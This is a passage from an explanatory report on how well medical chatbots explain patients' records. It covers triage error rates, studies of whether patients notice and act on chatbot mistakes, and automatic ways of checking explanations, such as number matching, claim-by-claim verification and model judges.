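The two missed emergencies may still do more harm than the 78 false alarms, since an untreated asthma attack can kill. But a chatbot could avoid missing any by sending everyone to the emergency room, so an under-triage rate means little without the over-triage rate. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, half of the 50 cases needed immediate emergency care, so a program that always recommended the emergency room would miss none of them and still get half the answers right. The six models tested got an average of 89% right, and their mistakes were more often about whether a patient needed a routine appointment or could stay at home.

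Over-triage also occurs in AI tools other than chatbots. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of several kinds of AI triage tool, over-triage rates ranged from 8% to 29% and under-triage rates from 2% to 17%.

Some over-triage is also reasonable caution. In the Mount Sinai study, 31 of the 83 over-triaged responses about patients who could stay at home came from one case, a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding. The physicians chose monitoring at home, but many doctors would find it reasonable to suggest an appointment. ChatGPT told none of the stay-at-home patients to go to the emergency room. Fowler's F is a clearer false alarm, because it contradicted his doctor's assessment and gave him nothing specific to do.

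A chatbot can reduce both kinds of error by telling patients what would change its advice. For the potassium result, it could write, "This can probably wait for a repeat test, but get help now if you feel very weak or your heartbeat becomes irregular." Doctors call this safety-netting. In the respiratory study, 100 questions needed it, and ChatGPT-5.5 did it fully in 88 answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 79 and Grok 4.1 in 70.

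## Whether patients notice errors and what they do next

The patient is the first and often the only person to read a chatbot's explanation, so many errors will go uncorrected unless the patient notices them. Patients can check some details themselves. They know whether they have had a stroke, and they can compare the numbers in the explanation with those in the portal. But many of them asked the chatbot because they couldn't interpret the record themselves, so they are badly placed to judge its interpretation.

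### What a patient can check alone

The table takes apart an explanation of the potassium result of 5.4, statement by statement.

| Statement in the explanation | How to check it | Can a patient do this alone? |
|---|---|---|
| "Your potassium was 5.4 on March 3" | Open the result in the portal | Yes |
| "You take lisinopril" | Look at the pill bottles | Yes |
| "Lisinopril can raise potassium" | Read the drug's leaflet | Usually |
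| "Lisinopril is probably why yours is high" | Compare the start date with earlier results and rule out other causes | Rarely |
| "This can wait until your next appointment" | Weigh the level against kidney function, symptoms and other drugs | No |

The fourth statement can be false even when the first three are true. Checking the easy facts is still worth a minute, because it can catch a misread digit or a drug the patient no longer takes. But a patient who finds three statements correct may trust the other two too much.

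*What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of self-diagnosis with AI voices, argues that laypeople have few independent grounds for checking an AI's recommendation because they haven't been trained to weigh one diagnosis against another or to judge how reliable the AI's output is in their own case. The recommendation can therefore sway them more easily.

### People with a chatbot did worse than the chatbot alone

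In most tests of medical chatbots, including the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health, researchers write the patient's messages. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues let ordinary people write their own messages.

One study recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them one or two of ten invented scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions that led to their choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four others listed the relevant conditions.

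Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| At least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
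|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model when given the whole scenario | 95% | 99% | 91% |
| Named at some point in the conversation with a participant | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Listed in the participant's final answer | under 35% | under 35% | under 35% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that a little under half of the control group succeeded. About 43% of participants chose the right action, with no significant difference between the groups, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models alone had chosen the right action 56% of the time.

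The drop from the first row to the second came partly from what the users told the chatbot. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message left out some information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap", the difference between a patient's own account and the tidy case a test supplies. Doctors close this gap by asking questions. In a classic outpatient study the paper cites, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

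The drop from the second row to the third is more relevant to catching errors. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions in their final answers, and 39% of those were on it. Someone who picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants did only about five percentage points better than chance.

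Users who report the right symptoms can still get the wrong answer. Two participants sent GPT-4o very similar descriptions of the student's headache, which pointed to bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark, quiet room and the other to go to the emergency room. The message that got the right advice began "I have suddenly developed the worst headache ever", according to The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean told the newspaper. Neither participant could see the other's answer, so the one who got the bad advice had no sign that anything was wrong.

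Some participants handled errors well. One held back a few symptoms and used them to test the conditions the chatbot suggested, and others steered the conversation away from a mistake. But when the researchers asked for reasons, two users' answers suggested they had treated the chatbot like a person. One said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The conversations took place between August and October 2024. Today's models are better and may ask for missing details more often. The participants weren't ill, had no record to consult and were paid £2.25, so a worried patient might try harder. A connected record would supply some of what these users left out, such as diagnoses and medications, though not how suddenly a headache began. It would do little to help a patient choose between three plausible explanations. Better models alone may not solve that problem either, since Llama 3 named a relevant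 condition in 99% of its attempts without a user, yet its users did no better than the others.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Bean and colleagues measured the outcome of whole conversations. Other researchers have shown people finished answers and asked whether they believed them.

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 chatbot answers about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. Ten answers were right and five were wrong. The table shows the participants' average judgments.

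| | Thought it accurate | Neutral | Thought it inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 75% | 11% | 14% |
| Wrong answers | 23% | 19% | 58% |

Participants could tell correct answers from wrong ones to some extent. They did best on heartburn, where only 11% accepted the wrong answer, and worst on the headache, where 36% did. Most adults have had heartburn or know someone who takes pills for it, while few know what disturbed vision with a headache might mean. The chatbot's wording made little difference. Participants generally thought it sounded confident even when it used tentative phrases, and disclaimers had mixed effects on whether they would seek a second opinion. Neither age nor self-rated health literacy predicted how much people trusted the answers.

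If wrong answers are rare, patients with a 58% chance of spotting each one may still reject more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose a patient reads 100 explanations and five are wrong. At these rates, the patient would reject about three of the five wrong ones and about 13 of the 95 right ones. Some of those 13 might contain advice worth following.

The study is small and has other weaknesses. No clinician reviewed Denecke and Gabarron's decisions about which answers were right, and everyone saw the answers in the same order. The questions were about common complaints, not anyone's own health record.

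Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found more discouraging results in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, which used answers that physicians had checked. The 300 participants could not reliably tell AI answers from doctors' answers, and they rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors'. The two studies asked different questions, and Denecke and Gabarron may have put people on their guard by asking directly whether the advice was accurate. Patients at home don't usually have anyone to prompt them in this way.

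Neither study gave people anything to check the answers against, but Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues did in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* (2026). They showed 338 business students, and then 563 online workers, real hospital discharge instructions beside a version that GPT-4o had written. In half the cases, the AI version contained important medical errors in three places. Readers could have found all three by comparing the texts line by line, without any medical knowledge.

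Participants trusted the correct versions more, but the difference was smaller among those who scored higher on "learned dependency", or habitual reliance on AI to solve problems, in a questionnaire they filled in before the task. In the second experiment, people with average dependency rated the correct version only about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale. That gap shrank by about 0.46 points for each extra point of dependency, so by this estimate it disappeared for someone less than half a point above the average. Putting key passages in bold made no significant difference in either experiment.

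Ahmed and colleagues measured trust and did not ask participants to point out the errors, so we don't know how many people found them. The participants were also reading a stranger's instructions rather than their own. Still, they were not very suspicious of a faulty version even with the original on the same screen, and most patients would have to open the portal separately to compare the two.

### Learning when to trust a chatbot

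Patients may learn from experience which answers to doubt. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with general reasoning questions, mostly on physics and probability. Each question had two options, and people who tried them beforehand got only 47% right. Participants answered 30 questions, then discussed five with a chatbot and could change their answers. They did not know that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

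| | Chatbot always right | Chatbot always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation | relied on it 67% of the time | relied on it 21% of the time |
| Participants got no feedback | persuaded 38% of the time | persuaded 48% of the time |

People who received feedback soon stopped listening to the bad chatbot, while those who didn't found it about as persuasive as the better one. Trust tended to be high from the beginning, rather than building as the chatbot proved itself, and fell only when people had evidence of mistakes. In another of the experiments, participants followed a chatbot's advice 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time.

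The always-wrong chatbot was set up to mislead people, unlike a health chatbot, and more is at stake in a medical question than in a physics puzzle. But patients are often in the same position as the group without feedback. If a chatbot wrongly tells the man with a creatinine of 1.52 that his kidneys are fine, he won't feel any different the next day, and his next blood test may be months away. Many minor problems also clear up by themselves, which can make a wrong explanation look right.

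Over a longer period, a chatbot can become part of how a patient deals with the whole health system. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, had 25 patients keep diaries for four weeks about how they used language models, then interviewed them. The patients used the models to work through decisions about care, communicate better with doctors, understand medical terms and get emotional support. In one example, a patient with a perforated eardrum turned to a model at several stages of treatment.

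Such a habit could leave an error uncorrected. A patient who uses one chatbot to prepare for an appointment and then to interpret what the doctor said may misunderstand the doctor's correction because of the chatbot's original mistake. But frequent contact with doctors also gives patients some of the feedback that helped Jones and colleagues' participants. The diary study was about the roles that models play in patients' lives, not the accuracy of their answers, so it can't show which effect is stronger. The researchers also told participants at the start that the models don't replace medical care, which may have made them more careful than most users.

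### Asking other patients

Someone who doubts an explanation but can't reach a doctor may ask other patients. In *Catch the Patient, Not the AI*, Feng He (2026) examined 337 discussions that mentioned AI on House086, China's largest online community for people with lymphoma (a blood cancer) and their caregivers. The forum has many experienced members who discuss test results and treatments in detail, so it should be a good place to catch a chatbot's mistakes.

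In 73% of the discussions, nobody who replied commented on the AI. In 76 discussions, the person posting had asked members to judge between conflicting sources, which nearly always included an AI's answer, and nobody commented on the AI in 71% of these. Members still responded to at least part of what the person wanted in 82% of all the discussions, usually by addressing the medical question or the fear behind it.

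Asking other members often helped. One caregiver got conflicting advice from two chatbots, Doubao and DeepSeek, on whether to continue a treatment after a worrying side effect. Members didn't say which chatbot was right, but they described how they had handled similar side effects and when to call a doctor. They rejected an AI's claim outright when it was risky and easy to check. When another caregiver asked whether insurance now covered an expensive lymphoma drug, as a chatbot had claimed, members quickly replied that patients still had to pay the full price.

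Members could also wrongly blame the AI. A frightened patient posted screenshots of lab results that a chatbot had described as alarming, and one member suggested that the chatbot had misread the report. Feng He later inspected the image and found no sign of a misreading, and the value was abnormal enough to cause concern. A patient who believed this member could have ignored a correct warning.

Other patients may know less than the chatbot. *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data* followed earlier work by the same team, which found that GPT-4 answered patients' questions about lab results more accurately and safely than users of sites such as Yahoo! Answers did. A lymphoma forum with long-standing members is probably better than a general question site, but its members can't examine the patient or open the full record.

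Some forum members also discouraged patients from taking their doubts to a doctor. One warned others never to use AI answers to confront their physician, and the few clinicians on the forum who discussed patients' use of AI mostly viewed it unfavorably. Following this advice may keep the appointment pleasant, but a patient who hides the chatbot's explanation loses the best chance of having an expert correct it.

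These figures describe only what people chose to post. A patient who spotted a mistake on their own would have had little reason to start a discussion. Feng He used a language model to help classify the discussions and checked the results without a second researcher, so the percentages are less certain than they look.

### Questions instead of conclusions

A chatbot can rely less on the patient's judgment by writing questions for the doctor. For example, instead of stating "Lisinopril is raising your potassium," which is hard for a patient to judge, it can suggest asking "Could lisinopril be raising my potassium?" so that the doctor can check.

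In *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data*, researchers in Florida and Texas gave GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3.2 the lab results, diagnoses and medications of nine older patients with chronic conditions. The models wrote 486 questions over three rounds. Three family physicians rated the questions, and the researchers revised their instructions to the models after each round.

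In the first round, the physicians considered 90% of the questions clinically valid. The rejected questions included some that wrongly linked insulin with thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. By the third round, two physicians accepted 97% and 100% of GPT-4o's questions, but the third accepted only 74%.

The researchers then tested 30 of the questions with 134 people with chronic conditions, who each imagined being a patient with similar lab results. About four-fifths of the questions scored at least 3.5 out of 5 for being easy to understand, and about two-thirds scored that high for usefulness. One of the best-rated questions was which signs of worsening kidney function to watch for at home. Nobody took the questions to a real appointment, so we don't know whether they would lead to better conversations or expose more errors.

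A question can contain a mistake too. In one question, GPT-4o described a creatinine of 4.81 mg/dL as very high and a sign of kidney trouble, then asked whether the patient needed different medications or a specialist. All three physicians approved it, but the same question with a misread number would frighten a patient needlessly. However, the doctor will usually have the real result on the screen and can correct the number in seconds.

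The list also has to be short enough for the visit. The models wrote 20 questions for each patient in the later rounds, and the researchers expect doctors and patients to use the best five to ten. Ten questions in a 15-minute appointment leave at most 90 seconds each. A list doesn't help someone who needs treatment tonight, so a chatbot should still tell the patient when a result can't wait for the appointment.

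### Individual cases of harm and benefit

Published cases can show how an error, or catching one, affects a patient's decisions. They need careful reading because they often leave out important details.

*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* reports that a ChatGPT user was hospitalized with bromism, or bromide poisoning, after following its advice on how to eat less salt. This is the best-known case of physical harm, and it shows that people do act on a chatbot's health advice, with results that can be serious. Because the case did not start with a medical record, it is not evidence of how well ChatGPT reads lab results or medication lists.

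A case from the lymphoma forum is closer to the subject, though the harm was emotional. A young caregiver gave an AI tool the radiology report of a parent who might have lymphoma. No biopsy had yet confirmed the diagnosis, so any prognosis was premature, but the tool replied that survival was unlikely. The caregiver asked the forum, "Do we still have hope?" Members described their own experiences and warned that AI often gives frightening readings, and the caregiver decided to wait for the pathology result and a specialist. The tool's reply is known only from the caregiver's post, and the published account doesn't include the parent's eventual diagnosis.

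Patients also report that AI helped where doctors had failed. Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 story in the *Independent* in which ChatGPT identified the cause of a child's chronic pain after 17 doctors had not. In another example, ChatGPT warned an OpenAI executive about an antibiotic.

In a more complicated success from the forum study, a doctor treating a member with lymphoma advised against a particular treatment for another recurring condition. An AI tool strongly recommended the treatment and supplied references. Experienced forum members pointed out that the treatment came in two forms, only one of which carried specific risks for people with weakened immune systems. The member went to other doctors, who acted in line with the advice from the AI and the forum.

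The published account establishes only that a second group of doctors made a different decision, not that AI caught a doctor's error, and it doesn't include the outcome of the treatment. The AI's recommendation also wasn't safe to use until the members distinguished between the two forms. A patient who had acted on it alone might have chosen the wrong one.

We can't tell from these cases how often AI explanations harm or help patients. People publish dramatic stories, and a newspaper is unlikely to report that a chatbot slightly misread a cholesterol result if no harm followed. Lawsuits are even more selective, because someone has to suffer serious harm, connect it to the chatbot and find a lawyer. A complaint also contains only allegations until a court has tested them. It is also hard to know what would have happened without AI. The user with bromism might have found equally bad advice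 through a search engine, and another doctor might have diagnosed the child a month later.

OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask health questions each week, so even very rare events would be common. If one in a million of them came to serious harm in a given week, that would be 300 people, and if one in 100,000 caught a serious mistake by a doctor, that would be 3,000. A few published stories of each kind would be consistent with those rates, but almost as consistent with rates a hundred times higher or lower.

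## Automatic checks on an explanation

Patients miss many errors in explanations of their records, so it would help if software caught some before patients saw them. Automatic checks range from simple programs that compare numbers to language models that review another model's work.

Suppose a 60-year-old man has these entries in his record:

- Potassium 5.4 mmol/L on March 3, marked H, range 3.5–5.1, with the comment "slightly hemolyzed"
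- Creatinine 1.52 mg/dL on March 3, marked H, range 0.7–1.3
- Hemoglobin 14.2 g/dL on March 3, range 13.5–17.5
- Lisinopril 10 mg daily, on the medication list

He had never had a potassium test before March 3. He stopped taking lisinopril two years ago, but nobody has updated the list. A chatbot gives him this explanation:

> Your potassium was 5.4 mmol/L on March 3, above the upper limit of 5.1. It was also high last spring. The lisinopril you take is causing this. Your creatinine was 1.25 mg/dL, which is normal. Your hemoglobin was 142 g/dL.

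The table shows which of its six faults each check should catch if it works as intended.

| Fault | Number matching | Plausibility limits | Links to entries | Claim-by-claim test | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemoglobin 142, not 14.2 | Yes | Yes | If someone opens the link | Yes | Probably |
| Creatinine 1.25, not 1.52 | Yes | No | If someone opens the link | Yes | Probably |
| Invented result from last spring | No | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
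| Lisinopril stated as the cause | No | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| Comment about the sample left out | No | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Lisinopril no longer taken | No | No | No | No | No |

### Matching numbers, units and dates

In the most mechanical check, a program picks out each number in the explanation, along with its test name, unit and date, and compares it with the same test in the record. It then lists the mismatches, which here would include the creatinine and the hemoglobin.

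The program has to match the test as well as the number. If it searched the whole record for "1.25", it might find a prescription for vitamin D, because a common capsule contains 1.25 mg. It also must allow harmless differences. Shang and colleagues, for example, accepted a range written as 2~4 instead of 2–4.

Some correct numbers, such as the man's eGFR of 52 and his creatinine converted to 134 µmol/L, will still cause false alarms because they aren't in the record. The program can avoid these alarms by repeating the calculations.

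Number matching misses the invented result because "high last spring" contains no value or exact date. It also ignores the words around a number, so "Your potassium was 5.4, which is normal" would pass unless the program also compared the value with its normal range.

### Plausibility limits

A plausibility check needs only the values and a table of limits for each test. It warns when a value is outside the range possible in a living person. A hemoglobin limit of 30 g/dL would flag a value of 142, but no sensible limit would flag a creatinine of 1.25.

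Tighter limits catch more errors but also block true results. A potassium of 8 is far outside the reference range, but doctors see it in patients with kidney failure. If a program rejected that value as a typing error, it would hold back an explanation that the patient needs urgently.

Unlike the other checks, this one doesn't depend on the record being correct, so it can also find errors in the record. It could have flagged the impossible changes in height and weight that Gemini accepted in the Google study.

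### Linking each sentence to its source

Another approach also takes the explanation and the record, and links each sentence about the patient to the record entry it came from. "It was also high last spring" has no matching entry, so a strict program would flag or remove it. A less strict one might wrongly link it to the March result because both are about potassium.

A linked entry may not support the sentence. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) reports that, in tests of GPT-4 with web search, up to 30% of its medical statements had no support in any source it provided. One answer recommended a starting dose for one type of defibrillator and cited a source that discussed only another type. These sources were web pages, but links to a patient's record can fail in the same way. The sentence about lisinopril would link to the medication list, which shows a prescription but not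 what raised the potassium.

The creatinine sentence would link to the correct result, 1.52. That helps only if the man opens the link and compares the numbers.

### Testing claim by claim

A stricter check splits the explanation into small claims and tests each one. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a system that does this for summaries of hospital stays:

1. A language model splits the summary into claims that each state one fact.
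2. The same model splits the patient's notes into facts.
3. For each claim, a search program retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 in the best versions.
4. The model compares the claim with those facts and labels it Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed, with a reason.

"Not Supported" covers claims that the record contradicts or only partly supports, while "Not Addressed" covers claims about matters the record doesn't mention. In one summary, VeriFact marked 27 of 30 claims as Supported. It rejected a claim that doctors had put the patient on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, since the reason recorded in the notes was a procedure.

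The check splits the sentence about lisinopril in the man's explanation into two claims. It labels "You take lisinopril" as Supported because the drug is on his medication list, but not "Lisinopril is causing your high potassium", because no entry establishes a cause. It also catches both wrong numbers and the invented result.

Splitting can also create errors. One sentence in the study listed several scans and the conditions those scans had ruled out. The model turned part of it into the claim that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound can't show. Some models also produce up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others, according to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) warn in *MedScore* that researchers have typically tested such systems on formulaic texts, so the systems are a poor match for medical answers.

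The checking model can also mistake evidence on the same topic for evidence that supports the claim. *MEDFACT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim about the normal range for AST, a liver enzyme. The models called the claim partly supported, even though the evidence described the test without giving a range.

For structured data, a database query can replace some of this judgment. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to turn each claim into a query. To check whether a patient had received a drug that widens blood vessels, the query combined the medication table with a reference source that lists such drugs. A query gives the same answer every time, but it can't check a claim against the free text of a visit note.

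For a claim that something is absent, such as "You have no history of anemia", the checker has to search the record for evidence against it, because no single entry can prove it. *VERGE* (2026), a system that finds symptoms of early-onset bowel cancer in clinical notes, does this for each symptom a model has marked absent.

### How accurate claim checking is

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on the records of 100 intensive care patients. Three clinicians labeled every claim, and the majority label counted as correct. For summaries written by a language model, VeriFact's best versions matched that label for 88.8% of single-fact claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. The clinicians agreed with one another 88.5% of the time on single-fact claims and 84.7% of the time on whole sentences.

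This comparison makes VeriFact look somewhat better than it is. A majority vote removes some of the individual clinicians' mistakes, so it is easier to match than a single clinician's labels. Most claims in these summaries were correct, so a program that labeled every claim Supported would also have scored well. The clinicians disagreed most about the claims a checker is meant to find, agreeing only 31% to 34% of the time on claims that at least one of them had marked Not Supported.

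VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors, partly because the doctors knew things that were not in the available notes. Even when the researchers merged the two negative labels, agreement was only about 79%. The same problem arises when a patient tells a chatbot something that is not in the record. If the man mentions that he has been vomiting and the explanation takes this into account, a checker that sees only the record will label a true statement Not Addressed.

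### Looking for what is missing

VeriFact can't detect omissions. It starts from the explanation, and nothing there leads it to the comment about the hemolyzed sample.

A program can list the important items in the record and check that the explanation mentions each one, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as important. For lab results, the list could include every H or L flag and every comment about the sample. For scan reports, Paschali and colleagues suggest a rule that checks for words describing severity and location and sends doubtful summaries to a person. Such a rule would catch a missing "mild", but it might also flag a summary that says "slightly thickened" instead.

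### A judge and a reviser

In the most flexible check, a model judge receives the question, the record, the explanation and a list of criteria. It gives a verdict and a reason for each criterion, and if it finds a fault, another model revises the explanation. Because the criteria can cover anything, the judge can look for false reassurance or a missing comment as well as wrong numbers.

A good revision of the man's explanation would correct both numbers, remove the invented result, mention the hemolyzed sample and say that lisinopril "may be contributing". It would still be wrong about lisinopril, because he no longer takes it. A worse revision might delete the sentence about creatinine. A judge that looked only for unsupported statements would accept that revision, although the man would no longer learn about a result that may point to kidney disease.

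Sayres and colleagues tried such a loop on Gemini's answers. When the judge flagged an answer on any criterion, a "critic" model revised it and the same judge scored it again. The table shows the number of faults in answers based on patients' full notes.

| Fault flagged by the judge | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the timeline | 162 | 4 | −98% |
| Did not point out a contradiction | 66 | 10 | −85% |
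| Made a statement the record did not support | 57 | 23 | −60% |
| Did not point out missing data | 23 | 6 | −74% |
| Misjudged the urgency | 4 | 3 | −25% |
| Did not explain its reasoning | 0 | 3 | – |

The paper's discussion reports that the loop reduced grounding errors by 89%, but the counts in its table fell from 57 to 23, a reduction of 60%.

Even the 98% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same judge flagged the errors and scored the repairs. The figure leaves out any timing error the judge missed at the start. A revision could also pass without becoming more accurate, for example by making a wrong date vaguer. Because a model's verdicts can vary between attempts, some answers might have passed the second time without any revision. Clinicians would have to read the revised answers to determine how many errors were corrected.

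Sayres and colleagues used the loop to test whether an automated process could identify and fix these faults, which would suggest that developers could train the original model to avoid them. The results support this modest conclusion, but the researchers did not present the loop as a real-world intervention.

### What a human audit found

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had people review a similar loop of automatic checking and rewriting. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini compared each claim with European guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote any rejected claims, in up to three rounds. The researchers ran each question three times with each of four search methods, which produced 1,920 final answers.

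The researchers reviewed all 606 claims that the checker rejected on its first pass. Only 284 (47%) were real errors. Of the rest, 235 agreed with the guidelines and 87 followed a different source or another version of the guidelines.

Rewriting a correct claim can make it wrong. Of the claims the checker still rejected in the final answers, 49 were real errors, and rewriting had introduced 17 of them.

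According to the paper, the loop reduced answers with real errors to 1.7%, but this figure counts only errors that the checker was still rejecting at the end. Without seeing the checker's verdicts, a physician reviewed 100 claims it had accepted and found five wrong. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 across the 1,920 answers, which is nearly one for every four answers. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from about one wrong claim for every 20 answers to one for every two, and the five errors were all small, such as a heart rate threshold of 175 instead of 170. Still, an answer that passes the checker is clearly less reliable than a reader would expect from the 1.7% figure.

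The study tested answers about guidelines, not explanations of patients' records. Checking a lab value against one row of a report should be easier than deciding whether a sentence contradicts a guideline, but interpreting a long, inconsistent set of notes may be harder.

### How closely a judge agrees with doctors

Paschali and colleagues measured how well their judge, GPT-5, agreed with the two radiologists in training, using a score called macro-F1. Across four questions about each summary, including whether it contained a hallucination, GPT-5 scored 0.55 with one radiologist and 0.56 with the other, while the radiologists scored 0.53 with each other.

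To calculate macro-F1, researchers first work out an F1 score for each label:

F1 = 2 × cases where both raters chose the label ÷ (cases where rater A chose it + cases where rater B chose it)

Macro-F1 is the average of these scores, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose a judge and a radiologist each find hallucinations in 20 of 100 summaries, but only six of these are the same summaries. They then agree that 66 summaries have none:

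- "Hallucination": 2 × 6 ÷ (20 + 20) = 0.30
- "No hallucination": 2 × 66 ÷ (80 + 80) ≈ 0.83
- Macro-F1: (0.30 + 0.83) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.56

The raters agree on 72 of the 100 summaries, but macro-F1 is 0.56 because it gives the rare label as much weight as the common one. This weighting is useful when the rare label is the one that matters. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-4o mini chose the right label for 71% of claims, but its macro-F1 was only 0.43 because it did badly on the less common labels, such as "refuted".

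In the example, 0.56 is also close to chance. If both raters picked 20 summaries at random, they would agree on about four, and macro-F1 would be 0.50. On hallucinations, GPT-5 scored 0.52 with each radiologist, and the radiologists scored 0.46 with each other, so there is little sign that any of the three could predict another's verdict. Agreement was better on whether a summary reflected the words the researchers had changed. GPT-5 scored about 0.60 on this question, which used a three-level scale where chance would give about 0.33.

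The radiologists hardly agreed with each other, so matching their level of agreement doesn't show that GPT-5 detects hallucinations as well as a radiologist does. Paschali and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the task, since people differ over what counts as a hallucination in a simplified text.

Agreement this low can't justify telling a particular patient that a summary is safe, but such a judge can still be useful for comparing models over thousands of summaries, because random errors tend to cancel out. When Paschali and colleagues repeated their analysis with MedGemma as the judge, its ranking of the models was consistent with GPT-5's.

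Judges can do better on other tasks. *Artificial Authority*, a review, describes a judge that rated the overall quality of summaries of patients' records. Its agreement with clinicians was 0.82, on a different scale where 1 also means perfect agreement. It took 22 seconds per summary, while physicians took about ten minutes.

### The arithmetic of checking

Even a fairly accurate checker raises many false alarms when most explanations are sound. If 50 of 1,000 explanations are faulty, a checker that catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones will flag 40 faulty explanations and 95 sound ones.

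| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of 1,000 explanations, 50 are faulty. The checker catches 40 of these, misses 10 and raises 95 false alarms, so only 30% of its warnings are right. It is still useful, because just 1.2% of the explanations it passes are faulty, compared with 5% before checking. If only 10 of the 1,000 explanations were faulty, the same checker would catch eight and raise 99 false alarms.

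A checker's false alarm rate can easily reach 10% when explanations contain many claims. If it wrongly flags one sound claim in 200, the chance that it flags at least one claim in a sound explanation with 20 claims is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%.

The harm from false alarms depends on how flagged explanations are handled. If the chatbot blocks every flagged explanation, 95 patients lose a good one. If it adds a warning instead, patients may learn to ignore the warnings because most of them are wrong. A person could also review the 135 flagged explanations, which is much less work than reading all 1,000.

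Automatic revision avoids that work but can spoil sound text. Suppose a reviser fixes 32 of the 40 faulty explanations that the checker caught and introduces an error into 10 of the 95 sound ones. The number of faulty explanations falls from 50 to 28:

- 10 that the checker missed
- 8 that the reviser failed to fix
- 10 that the reviser spoiled

### When the writer and the checker make the same mistake

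This arithmetic assumes that the checker catches 80% of the errors the model really makes. Researchers often measure the catch rate on errors they have planted, and it may be lower for the model's own errors if the checker has the same weaknesses. Suppose 25 of the 50 faulty explanations result from a shared weakness, and the checker catches none of them. If it still catches 80% of the other 25, or 20, it misses 30 faulty explanations instead of 10 and still raises 95 false alarms.

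Models can share mistakes because they learned from similar text. In the VeriFact study, the same Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims. A check can also miss an error if it relies on the same faulty input as the explanation. If the man uploads a photo and the software misreads his creatinine as 1.25, comparing the explanation with that reading will not reveal the error. A separate text-recognition program could provide a second reading for comparison.

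Masimov and colleagues found some evidence that checkers share errors. They had GPT-5.4 review the first checker's decisions using the same guideline passages. GPT-5.4 also rejected 113 of the 235 claims that the first checker had wrongly rejected, but only 11 of 300 that the first checker had accepted. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, they would have overlapped less. The passages may partly explain the overlap, since a misleading one could have led both models to the same mistake.

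A model can still catch errors in its own answers. GPT-5.4, which had written the answers, rejected 234 of the 284 claims that were real errors when given the guideline passages. Another model had already caught these errors, so they may have been the easier ones.

Disagreement between two checkers can also help locate errors. The physician found three errors among the 11 claims that the first model accepted and GPT-5.4 rejected, compared with two among the 89 that both models accepted.

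### Errors in the record itself

Every check against the record relies on the record being correct, so the claim that the man takes lisinopril passes them all. A better judge wouldn't help, because lisinopril is on his medication list and nothing else in the record contradicts that.

Chung and colleagues point out that a mistake can also survive a correction. Even if a new note corrects a wrong diagnosis, a checker may retrieve an older note and mark the wrong diagnosis as Supported. A checker may also flag true statements about a patient's earlier care as Not Addressed if the records of that care are at another hospital.

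Software can find some errors from the record alone. Plausibility limits catch impossible values, and a program can look for entries that contradict each other, such as a drug that is on the current list although a later note says the doctor stopped it. But a program can't detect a wrong entry that looks ordinary and conflicts with nothing else in the record. Catching that error requires outside information. A pharmacy's refill history might show that a patient hasn't collected his lisinopril for two years, or the chatbot could ask him whether he still takes it before explaining his potassium result.

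## Clinician review, company testing and regulation

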